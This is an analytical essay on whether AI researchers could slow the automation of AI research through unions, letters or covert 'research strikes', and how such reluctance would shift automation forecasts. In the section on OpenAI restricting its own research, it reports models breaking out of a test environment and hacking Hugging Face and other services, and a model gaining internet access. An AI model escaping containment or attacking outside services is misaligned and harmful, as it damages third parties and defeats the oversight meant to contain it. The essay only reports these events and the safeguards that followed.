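Very few researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic seem to refuse to use agents, and one who quietly withholds work can usually delay the company only until somebody else does it. A long delay would probably require many researchers who are hard to replace to agree on what they want and act together. They would also need protection from dismissal, or enough money not to fear it. Rivals would have to leave the work undone too, because otherwise the protest would only change which company did it.

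AI company staff have acted together several times since 2018, though never to slow the automation of their own research.

### What happened when staff protested

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. The protest led Google to let the contract lapse the following year, but it didn't stop the programme. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. The US military has since reportedly used Maven for targeting in its war with Iran (Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*).

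OpenAI's staff won a faster victory in November 2023. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he returned within a week of his dismissal.

OpenAI's employees had little to fear from dismissal, because nobody could have replaced nine-tenths of the staff and Microsoft had promised them jobs. Microsoft's offer strengthened their threat to leave because it would have gained the people as well as the work, whereas a rival ready to take up the work normally weakens a protest. But the employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Researchers can evidently organise over a weekend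 to protect their company's growth, but getting the same people to slow it down would be much harder.

Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. They were a tiny part of its workforce, and it could do without them.

Two employee letters in 2026 also failed. In the first, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI opposed letting the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. In April, more than 600 Google employees, including directors and vice-presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon anyway. By early May, seven companies had such agreements, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*.

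Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* compares the April letter with the Maven petition and concludes that the old leverage no longer works. But the Maven petition had thousands of signatures, which made it the stronger protest. Giving in to employees had also become riskier. After Anthropic refused a similar deal, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google employees blamed layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry for weakening their position. All three explanations could be true, and two failed letters are too few to distinguish between them.

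### The union at Google DeepMind

Some Google DeepMind staff in London decided that letters were not enough. Interest in a union had grown since February 2025, when Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Several hundred employees petitioned against the change, and Google ignored them, according to an employee writing in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*.

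In the spring of 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on whether to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with them. The union announced that 98 percent were in favour. Only union members voted, although some headlines reported that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise.

On 5 May they asked management in a letter to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, and gave it ten working days to reply. Google refused on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a public body that mediates in workplace disputes (CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026)). The talks went badly, and John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union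 and had acted in good faith throughout.

On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order an employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would bind the company (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). By 1 December the staff expected to vote soon. The vote would cover about 1,200 people, and the union would win if more of them voted for it than against it (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

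The organisers hope more than half of the office will vote. If exactly 600 people vote, 301 votes will win recognition. The union would then have the right to negotiate for everyone, but it would have the proven support of only a quarter of the staff, which is a weak basis for a strike.

The union could also lose. Workers at Rockstar Games voted against a recognition deal in November, days after the company released *Grand Theft Auto VI* (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*). The legal process can be slow, too. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the committee took more than a year to rule that the union was not entitled to (Central Arbitration Committee, 2026, *Recognition Decision*).

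Organising has become easier in some ways. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had been part of the union effort, resigned in October over military contracts and published her employment agreement, which banned her from ever criticising the company. Google then moved to amend such clauses. This may have been the campaign's clearest success so far, and it came from one person's resignation and the bad publicity that followed.

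### What the staff are asking for

The main dispute is about military use. The staff want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, and set up an independent ethics body. They also want better protection for whistleblowers and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

Staff also raise automation, but much less prominently. The employee writing in ZNetwork listed the subjects the union would negotiate, and put "assurances over automation-led redundancies" after the use of staff's work and the military contracts. *Google DeepMind workers are unionizing over AI military contracts* (Weatherbed, 2026) reports that staff also want to negotiate over any use of AI that would materially affect their roles, workloads or job security. In a separate campaign in July 2026, more than 4,500 employees elsewhere at Google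 demanded protection from layoffs (TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026)).

None of these demands would require Google to automate AI research more slowly. Protection from redundancy could even speed it up by giving researchers less reason to hide what agents can do. The right to refuse might matter more. If it covered any moral objection, someone who believed automated AI research endangered everyone could openly refuse to work on it and keep their job. But Google could give the work to a colleague who didn't object, so the right would delay automation only if many people used it or those who did were very hard to replace.

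Google's lawyers also argue that staff may bargain over pay, hours and holidays but not over which contracts the company accepts. They are probably right about what the law can force Google to discuss, since Britain's compulsory procedure covers only those three subjects unless both sides agree to add others. The union would need another form of pressure to win the rest of its demands.

### A strike that managers cannot see

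DeepMind staff have considered a research strike in which they would withhold major improvements to products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant. They would continue with less important updates, "avoiding detection", according to a Guardian report quoted by Lovely. Roy and his fellow machinists did something similar when they kept their output under a limit and looked busy.

Roy's colleagues only wanted their managers to leave them alone, whereas strikers want a concession. Managers therefore have to know that a strike is happening, even if they cannot tell who is taking part. Researchers can hide who is taking part in a way that factory workers could not, because important research results are rare and unpredictable.

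Suppose a team finds an average of one significant improvement to Gemini per quarter, at random times. Even if everyone is working hard, it will find none in about 37 percent of quarters, so a manager can't conclude much from one bad quarter. But 20 such teams together should find about 20 improvements per quarter, or about 10 if half of the staff are on strike. If everyone were working, the total would be that low by chance only about once in a hundred quarters. Managers would therefore know that something was wrong, but would struggle to work out who to blame.

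By the same calculation, a research strike needs more than one researcher in twenty. If only that many take part, the expected total falls from 20 to 19, and nobody will notice.

Strikers would also struggle to check on one another, unlike the men in the bank wiring room. A researcher who promised to hold back and then found a large improvement could call it an accident and would still get the credit. Another who did nothing unusual could claim to be on strike. Managers, however, might be able to see from agents' logs that somebody had suddenly stopped running ambitious experiments.

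Strikers also lose legal protection by acting in secret. In Britain, a union normally has to hold a ballot and warn the employer before its members can strike without risking dismissal. The dispute must also be mainly about their own employment, so the law would probably protect a strike over automation and redundancies better than one over the Pentagon's use of Gemini. A strike to reduce the danger of AI to the public might be just as hard to defend legally. Most frontier AI researchers work in the United States, where the law generally doesn't protect people who stay on the payroll but refuse part of their work. An open, complete walkout would be safer legally, but managers would know who had joined it.

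No research strike had come to light by early December 2026. A well-hidden strike might go unnoticed, but its organisers would eventually have to announce it to get anything in return. Liguori, who thinks AI companies could not afford a strike, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

A strike confined to London would also leave Google with plenty of researchers, because DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe. Steinhorn reports that some employees at Anthropic are becoming more open to organising, partly because they worry about how the company concentrates power. One DeepMind employee thought fear of human extinction could start a union movement in the United States, where it troubles AI researchers more than military contracts do. But these are the impressions of a few people who want unions to spread. Fewer than 4 percent of Americans in computing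 and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

Many more people, from several competing companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They share a worry about automation, but they did not promise to withhold any work. The much smaller group that has discussed a strike works for a single company, and its main dispute is about something other than automation.

### Whether leverage is rising or falling

Lovely, a journalist who has written a book about the race to automate human work, thinks AI researchers have about as much leverage now as they will ever have. They are essential to training better models, and some can command pay packages worth a billion dollars. But the systems they are building could replace them. Once AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to buy chips instead of hiring researchers. When Lovely wrote this in May 2026, some people were predicting full automation by the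 end of the year, but Lovely expected it to take longer.

Some of DeepMind's staff agree. They told Steinhorn that they should organise now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too.

Steinhorn's article also gives reasons to think researchers' power will last. DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it has not laid anyone off in years. Skilled researchers are scarce, and models change so quickly that a new recruit's training may be out of date by the time it ends. But fast change also makes experienced researchers' knowledge out of date. Liguori's point that models need continuous maintenance is also weaker than it sounds, because agents are taking over some of that work, such as checking training runs.

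High pay is also ambiguous evidence of whether researchers could hold back together. It shows that a researcher can bargain well alone, but someone who can get a large rise by threatening to leave has less need of a union.

The two sides could both be right, at different times. Take the ten-week project from earlier, with eight weeks of coding and two weeks of choosing what to do and checking the results. Suppose everyone who works on such projects goes on strike for ten weeks:

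| What agents can do | Projects finished in ten weeks without a strike | Projects lost in a ten-week strike |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| All of the coding | 5 | 5 |
| All of the coding, and the choosing and checking 90 percent as well as people | 5 | 0.5 |

When agents take over the coding, the company comes to depend on two weeks of human work for every project, and a strike does five times as much damage. When agents can also do those two weeks of work nearly as well as the researchers, a strike costs the company only a tenth of its output. The researchers' leverage therefore rises while their work is the last bottleneck, then collapses before full automation, once agents are good enough to get the company through a strike.

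How good that is depends on what the strikers want. If a concession would lose the company the equivalent of two projects, it should give in only when a strike would lose it more. In the example, a strike would do so until agents are 60 percent as good as people at choosing and checking. Strikers could still win a smaller concession, equivalent to 0.4 of a project, until agents were 92 percent as good.

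The company would lose far more by agreeing to stop using agents for research. If it went back to human coding, it would lose four projects every ten weeks for as long as the ban lasted, so it would do better to endure a ten-week strike and lose five projects once. This supports Lovely's view that AI workers can influence whether their employers sign a contract with the Pentagon but cannot dissuade them from automating AI research. It also fits what has happened at Google, which was willing to change its rule against criticism but not to give up its military work.

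Real companies won't follow the table exactly. Agents could work through a backlog during a short strike, so the losses might take weeks to appear. Some researchers would refuse to join. Researchers who mainly write code lose their leverage in the second row, when their colleagues gain it. Many people at OpenAI may already be past their peak leverage, since their colleagues said they would trade a large part of their teams for frontier agents.

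As the number of essential employees shrinks, they should find it easier to organise, because ten people can trust one another more readily than a thousand can. But ten people are also cheaper to buy off. A company could offer each of them $10 million to keep working. That would cost $100 million, a small sum for a frontier AI company that would otherwise lose months of research.

The frontier companies in late 2026 seem to be near the second row. Agents write most of the code at Anthropic, but people still lead most of its research and development. If OpenAI reaches its goal of an automated AI researcher in March 2028, its staff's leverage could start to fall before then, but that leverage could last for many years if agents remain poor at choosing experiments.

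Nobody will be able to identify the peak of researchers' leverage until it has passed, and the best clue will be how well agents choose experiments and check results. This gives researchers who plan to strike another reason to hide what agents can do, because a team that proves its agents can choose good experiments also shows the company how to manage without the team.

Delay also helps the employer if employees are about to lose leverage. DeepMind's staff asked for recognition in May and were still waiting for a ballot in December. There is no sign that Google has drawn out the process for this reason. But if the committee took as long as it did in the Apple shop case, it would rule around the end of 2027, about three months before OpenAI's target date.

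### What staff could secure while they are needed

Staff who expect to lose their leverage could use it to secure rights that outlast it, as New York's printers did when they traded control over typesetting for lifetime jobs. DeepMind's history is a warning about how to do this. When its founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them about twice as much, because Mark Zuckerberg would not guarantee oversight by an independent ethics board. Google agreed to such a board and promised that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology.

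The board met once, in 2015. Two years later the founders tried to break away, but Google raised their pay and their staff's, and they stayed. Google later dropped its own public pledge on weapons and, in 2026, agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work. The founders had obtained strong promises when Google needed them to sell, but after the sale they had no good way to enforce them and a growing financial reason not to try.

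A union agreement would not automatically solve this problem. In Britain, courts will not normally enforce one unless both sides have agreed in writing that it is legally binding. Terms that become part of each employee's contract are easier to enforce, so staff would be wise to put the most important terms in those contracts.

Researchers would also have to choose rights that remain useful once agents can do their jobs. The right to refuse work, which DeepMind's staff want, would then be of little use, because Google could give the work to an agent. A guarantee of several years' pay would still protect researchers who were no longer needed, but it would not slow automation. To keep some control over the pace, researchers would need a rule that humans must approve agents' most important results, and someone outside the company with the power to enforce it.

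## What employee resistance would change in forecasts

A successful research strike could postpone the point when AI systems can do most AI research. It could also slow the research while people still do part of it, or after AI has taken it over. The main forecasting models have no term for staff reluctance at any of these stages, so anyone estimating its effect has to work from the models' other terms.

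### How forecasters turn automation into speed

Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), is one of the simplest, with eight parameters. It relies on Amdahl's law. If agents do a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly, people can spend all their time on the rest, and the same staff get through 1/(1 − *f*) times as much. Kwa guessed that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which makes staff 1.33 to 2 times as productive. Research output then depends on labour and computing power:

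research output = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

Here *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes. The software feedback loop then raises *f*, because better software and more chips let agents do more of the work. In the median run, agents do more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032. This date depends most on how much better AI must become to take over more tasks and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

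The model's closest term to reluctance is *L*, for labour. Kwa's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so if half of the staff stopped working altogether, research output would fall by only 6 to 22 percent, because computing power contributes more than labour does. But the calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for an engineer who alone knows how to rescue a failing training run. It also leaves out people who work hard but keep tasks from agents. They lower *f*, which in the model depends only on what AI can do. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or is "deliberately slowed".

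*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a more elaborate model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, human researchers are obsolete and AI improves itself. The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

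In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project published a shortcut for estimating from three numbers when the Automated Coder will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that AI was making coding at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 if the gain is the speed-up minus 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and would have to reach 19, a 20-fold speed-up. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If growing reluctance among staff raised the doubling time to six months, the Automated Coder would arrive about four months later.

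The group now forecasts on the condition that AI progresses "as fast as is technically feasible". It had not previously made clear whether its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. It now deliberately excludes them, so readers who expect staff to slow progress have to add that delay themselves.

Forecasters should add a delay only for new reluctance to automate research. Kokotajlo's estimates draw partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the speed-ups staff report already reflect any work they keep from their AI agents. If researchers have always withheld a tenth of the work their agents could do, the trend already includes the effect, and a forecaster who allowed for it again would count it twice.

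The AI Futures Project also dates the Automated Coder in two other ways, by extrapolating AI companies' revenue and by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that agents complete in METR's tests. Neither method depends much on whether researchers are willing to automate their own work, but the coding speed-up does. If researchers were becoming much more reluctant, the speed-up method should give a later date than the other two. All three gave similar dates, which is evidence against a large delay. The evidence is weak because the forecasters chose many of the numbers by judgement and admit that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing beliefs.

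### How far apart the forecasts are

A delay of four months is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

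Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In October, Epoch AI had answered "Not yet" when asking whether AI could automate AI research.

Forecasts also change a lot without any change in what staff do. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kwa found that changing one parameter in the group's original model could shift the date from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can handle comes more easily than the last.

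So nobody could detect a four-month delay by comparing a forecast with the date automation arrives. The delay might still matter a great deal to people trying to prepare, because if Patel is right, four months is about a sixth of the time left before AI matches the best researchers.

### A tenth of the work

Amdahl's law also gives a measure of how much more staff can slow research near the end of the process than at the beginning. As an illustration, suppose agents take over a share *a* of the work on a project and do it *s* times as fast as people. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

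1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

If agents work 20 times as fast as people (*s* = 20) and do 90 percent of the work, the project goes 6.9 times as fast as it would with people alone. If the staff keep another tenth of the work for themselves, so that agents do only 80 percent, it goes 4.2 times as fast. A project that would take people alone 100 weeks then takes 24 weeks instead of 14.5.

| Share of the work agents could do | Speed-up if they do all of it | Speed-up if staff keep back a tenth of the project | Speed lost |
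|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 4.2 | 40% |
| 99% | 16.8 | 6.5 | 61% |

The tenth that staff keep back adds 9.5 weeks to the project in every row. This makes little difference when the project would have taken more than 70 weeks, but it more than doubles the time when agents could have finished in six weeks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that growth slows "as humans become the limiting factor" if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly.

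An employer also has the most to gain from finding those 9.5 weeks when they make up most of the project. A manager might never notice them in the first row, but in the last row the manager can see that a few human tasks take up nearly all the remaining time, and would probably try agents on those tasks next. The formula therefore shows how much staff could slow a project at a given moment, but not how long they could keep doing so.

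It also treats the project as a series of steps, each waiting for the one before. Less time is wasted if agents can start on something else while they wait for a person. Kwa's model has the same strict form, which Kwa chose partly to be cautious about how fast automation would go. In the AI Futures Project's model, faster work on some tasks can make up slightly for slower work on others.

### The fastest of four companies

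Forecasts usually give the date when the first company will reach a milestone, so a delay at one company matters only if the others are late too. Suppose four companies would otherwise reach the milestone at the same time, and staff reluctance delays each by six months on average. If the delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones are rare, the first company to reach the milestone will be late by an average of 6/4, or 1.5, months.

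The average is so low because the milestone arrives as soon as any one of the four companies gets through its delay, which is four times as likely to happen in a given week as it would be with only one company. A single company's delay has a 37 percent chance of lasting more than six months, but the chance that all four delays last that long is less than 2 percent.

The length of the shortest delay depends on how the delays are distributed. If each of the four were equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months, the average delay would still be six months, but the shortest would average 2.4 months. If every delay were exactly six months, the shortest would also be six months.

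Whether the delays are independent matters at least as much. Researchers at different companies read the same essays, sign the same letters and move between employers, so their reluctance might rise at the same time. Suppose half of the average delay comes from a cause that affects all four companies equally, and the other half is independent. The first company would then be 3.75 months late, two and a half times as late as in the original example. A pacing agreement that the companies could verify would be such a cause, so an open agreement could affect a forecast more than secret restriction at every company.

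One company is usually ahead, though. If the leader is three months ahead and only its staff hold back, they can delay the automation of AI research by at most three months, because the second company would then get there first. A slowdown by all the American companies has a similar limit. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis that put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. If Chinese developers carried on at the same speed, an American slowdown could delay automation by about seven months at most. The limit would be higher if Chinese progress depends on copying American methods, since there would be fewer new ones to copy.

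### When chips are the limit

Staff have less power over the pace of research if most of the time is spent waiting for chips. Suppose 50 weeks of the 100-week project are spent waiting for experiments to run, which extra labour cannot shorten. The other 50 weeks of work shrink to about 7 if agents do 90 percent of it, or 12 if they do 80 percent. The whole project then takes about 57 weeks, a speed-up of 1.7, or 62 weeks, a speed-up of 1.6. Keeping that extra tenth of the work from agents reduces the project's speed by 8 percent, compared with 40 percent when computing power was not a constraint.

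Extra labour may be able to make up for some of the missing chips, for example by designing experiments that need fewer of them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In its version, *L* is the amount of thinking that goes into the research, by people and AI together, and *C* is computing power:

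speed of progress = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well thinking can replace computing power. If it is below zero, progress has a maximum speed however many AI researchers a company adds. At −1, the formula gives the same result as the project that spends half its time waiting for chips. The table applies other values to the same project, with computing power held fixed:

| Value of ρ | Maximum speed-up | Speed-up if agents do 90% | Speed-up if agents do 80% | Speed lost |
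|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence on chips | None | 6.9 | 4.2 | 40% |
| 0 | None | 2.6 | 2.0 | 22% |
| −0.2 | 32 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 19% |
| −0.4 | 6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 16% |
| −1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8% |

Estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. That is because it finds a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold implausible, given the many ways to get more out of each chip. AI can stop a bad experiment early or test an idea on a smaller model, whereas a washing-machine factory has no such options. Forethought put the chance of a rapid explosion in software progress despite limited computing power at 10 to 40 percent.

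The direct evidence on ρ is poor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and the two versions of its model gave conflicting estimates of how easily labour can replace computing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that in March 2024, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined a company with 900 times as much thinking power. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named how long experiments take to run as the main limit.

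These figures probably understate the effect if staff hold back their judgement instead of their labour. When chips are scarce, choosing the right experiment matters more, because a bad one takes chips that a good one needed. In a survey cited by Forethought, eight AI researchers imagined that everyone at their company was as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. A researcher who lets agents run mediocre experiments and keeps quiet about a better one could therefore waste a large share of the computing power, even with every chip in use.

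### What happened when OpenAI restricted its own research

For safety and security reasons, OpenAI's managers imposed restrictions in the summer of 2026 that kept the company from using its chips as planned. The restrictions are not evidence of staff resistance, but they offer a rare view of what a company does with its chips in that situation, and they show how easily research can move around an obstacle.

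Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI shut down a training service on 20 July and restored it with tighter rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model tries things and earns rewards for success. Until 6 August, most of the computing power that Astra still used for such training went to testing the new safeguards.

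On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and allowed it to run only in more secure environments. In the following week, Astra's use of computing power in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent, while other models' use rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in that work, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

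The July shutdown cut total training sharply, while the August rules barely changed it, probably because OpenAI shut down a service that supported many projects and the rules applied to one class of model. The effect of staff resistance might also depend on how many projects it disrupts. If the people training one model refused to continue, the company would soon use their chips for something else. But research could slow across the whole company if the few engineers who maintain a service that every team needs refused to repair it.

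Substitution might be even easier when staff resist than it was in August. OpenAI's managers had forbidden the work, so nobody could move it to another team. But if a researcher is reluctant, managers can give the same model and chips to a willing colleague. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the August figures as a measure of what a restriction achieves "inside one company that wanted it to work".

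The 85 percent is a share of chips, however, and the replacement work may have been less useful. If researchers had thought it more valuable than the Astra work, they would presumably have been doing it already. If each reassigned chip was half as productive as before, OpenAI would have made up for only about 43 percent of the lost Astra research, even though almost all its chips were in use.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with a significant number of other Astra jobs. It was moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, so the restrictions changed the order of the research as well as its speed. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating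 its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Permanent safeguards could cause more delay than these pauses. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, monitoring would therefore take one-sixth of them. Over a year, that equals two months' use of all the chips, compared with less than four weeks for the two pauses together. Employees who persuaded their company to adopt such a safeguard might therefore slow its work more than a short strike would, and managers could defend the delay as ordinary caution.

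### Before, during and after full automation

Reluctance has a limited effect on when agents first become able to do most of the work. That date depends largely on chips and on research at several companies, and the company with the shortest delay sets it. A late start delays the later milestones, but the acceleration that follows may be no slower and could be faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that began six months late would begin with about twice the computing budget. Kokotajlo has suggested that a later start might lead to a very fast takeoff for this reason.

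Resistance would have the greatest effect during partial automation, when agents can do most of the work but still need people for the rest. Keeping a tenth of the work from agents can then reduce a project's speed by 40 percent, or perhaps by 8 to 22 percent if the project also depends on chips. How long the slowdown lasts matters as much as how large it is. If reluctance made research 20 percent slower throughout a period of partial automation that would otherwise last two years, it would add six months. If a manager found a way around the reluctance after three months, the delay would be only about three weeks. A rival without the same problem could shorten either delay.

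Once AI can do all of the research, and choose and check it as well as people can, human reluctance no longer affects the speed of research, but other limits still do. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that some steps must happen in sequence however many AI researchers are available. For example, some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers are also useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work.

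Trammell argues that standard models let a company double its speed again and again just by adding more researchers. In Trammell's version, the result depends on how fast companies get better at dividing up research. If this keeps pace with the growing number of AI researchers, progress accelerates as it does in the standard models. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or research speeds up and then settles at a steady rate. Employee resistance would not affect any of this, so forecasters who blamed it for such a slowdown would be wrong.

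People would keep some control over the speed of research if a company still needed their approval. As *s* grows very large, the speed-up in the formula approaches 1/(1 − *a*). If human review takes up 2 percent of the original work, research can never go more than 50 times as fast, however good the agents become. At 5 percent, the limit is 20 times. But if ρ is −0.4, computing power already limits research to six times its old speed, and a review that takes 2 percent of the work would slow it only a little more. Required review therefore matters most in scenarios where computing power is less of a limit, which are also the ones with the fastest acceleration.

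### What would justify a later date

Forecasters should not change their dates because of a resignation or an open letter alone, since neither shows that less research is getting done. They would have better reason to change them if researchers' coding speed-ups began to grow more slowly than AI companies' revenue and agents' scores in outside tests. That would suggest that agents were improving but AI researchers were not getting the full benefit. Forecasters would still need to rule out a chip shortage or a company's decision to shift computing power from research to customers, since either could produce the same pattern.

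A simultaneous slowdown at several companies would justify forecasting a longer delay than a slowdown at one company, especially if Chinese developers slowed down too. A months-long drop in the total computing power used for frontier research would also justify a longer delay, because OpenAI's total hardly changed in August. A legal requirement for human review would be a reason to expect slower progress after full automation, but only if finished work was piling up awaiting approval.

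Even a real change in staff reluctance would take time to detect. If staff became more reluctant tomorrow and the doubling time in Kokotajlo's estimate rose from five months to six, a coding speed-up of 2 would grow to 3.0 after six months instead of 3.3. No survey could reliably detect that difference, since the evidence Kokotajlo weighed for 2026 ranged from a speed-up of 1.04 in METR's study to 4 in Anthropic's survey. After a year the speed-up would be 5.0 instead of 6.3, which is easier to detect, but by then more than half of the 21 months that Kokotajlo's figures allow would have passed.
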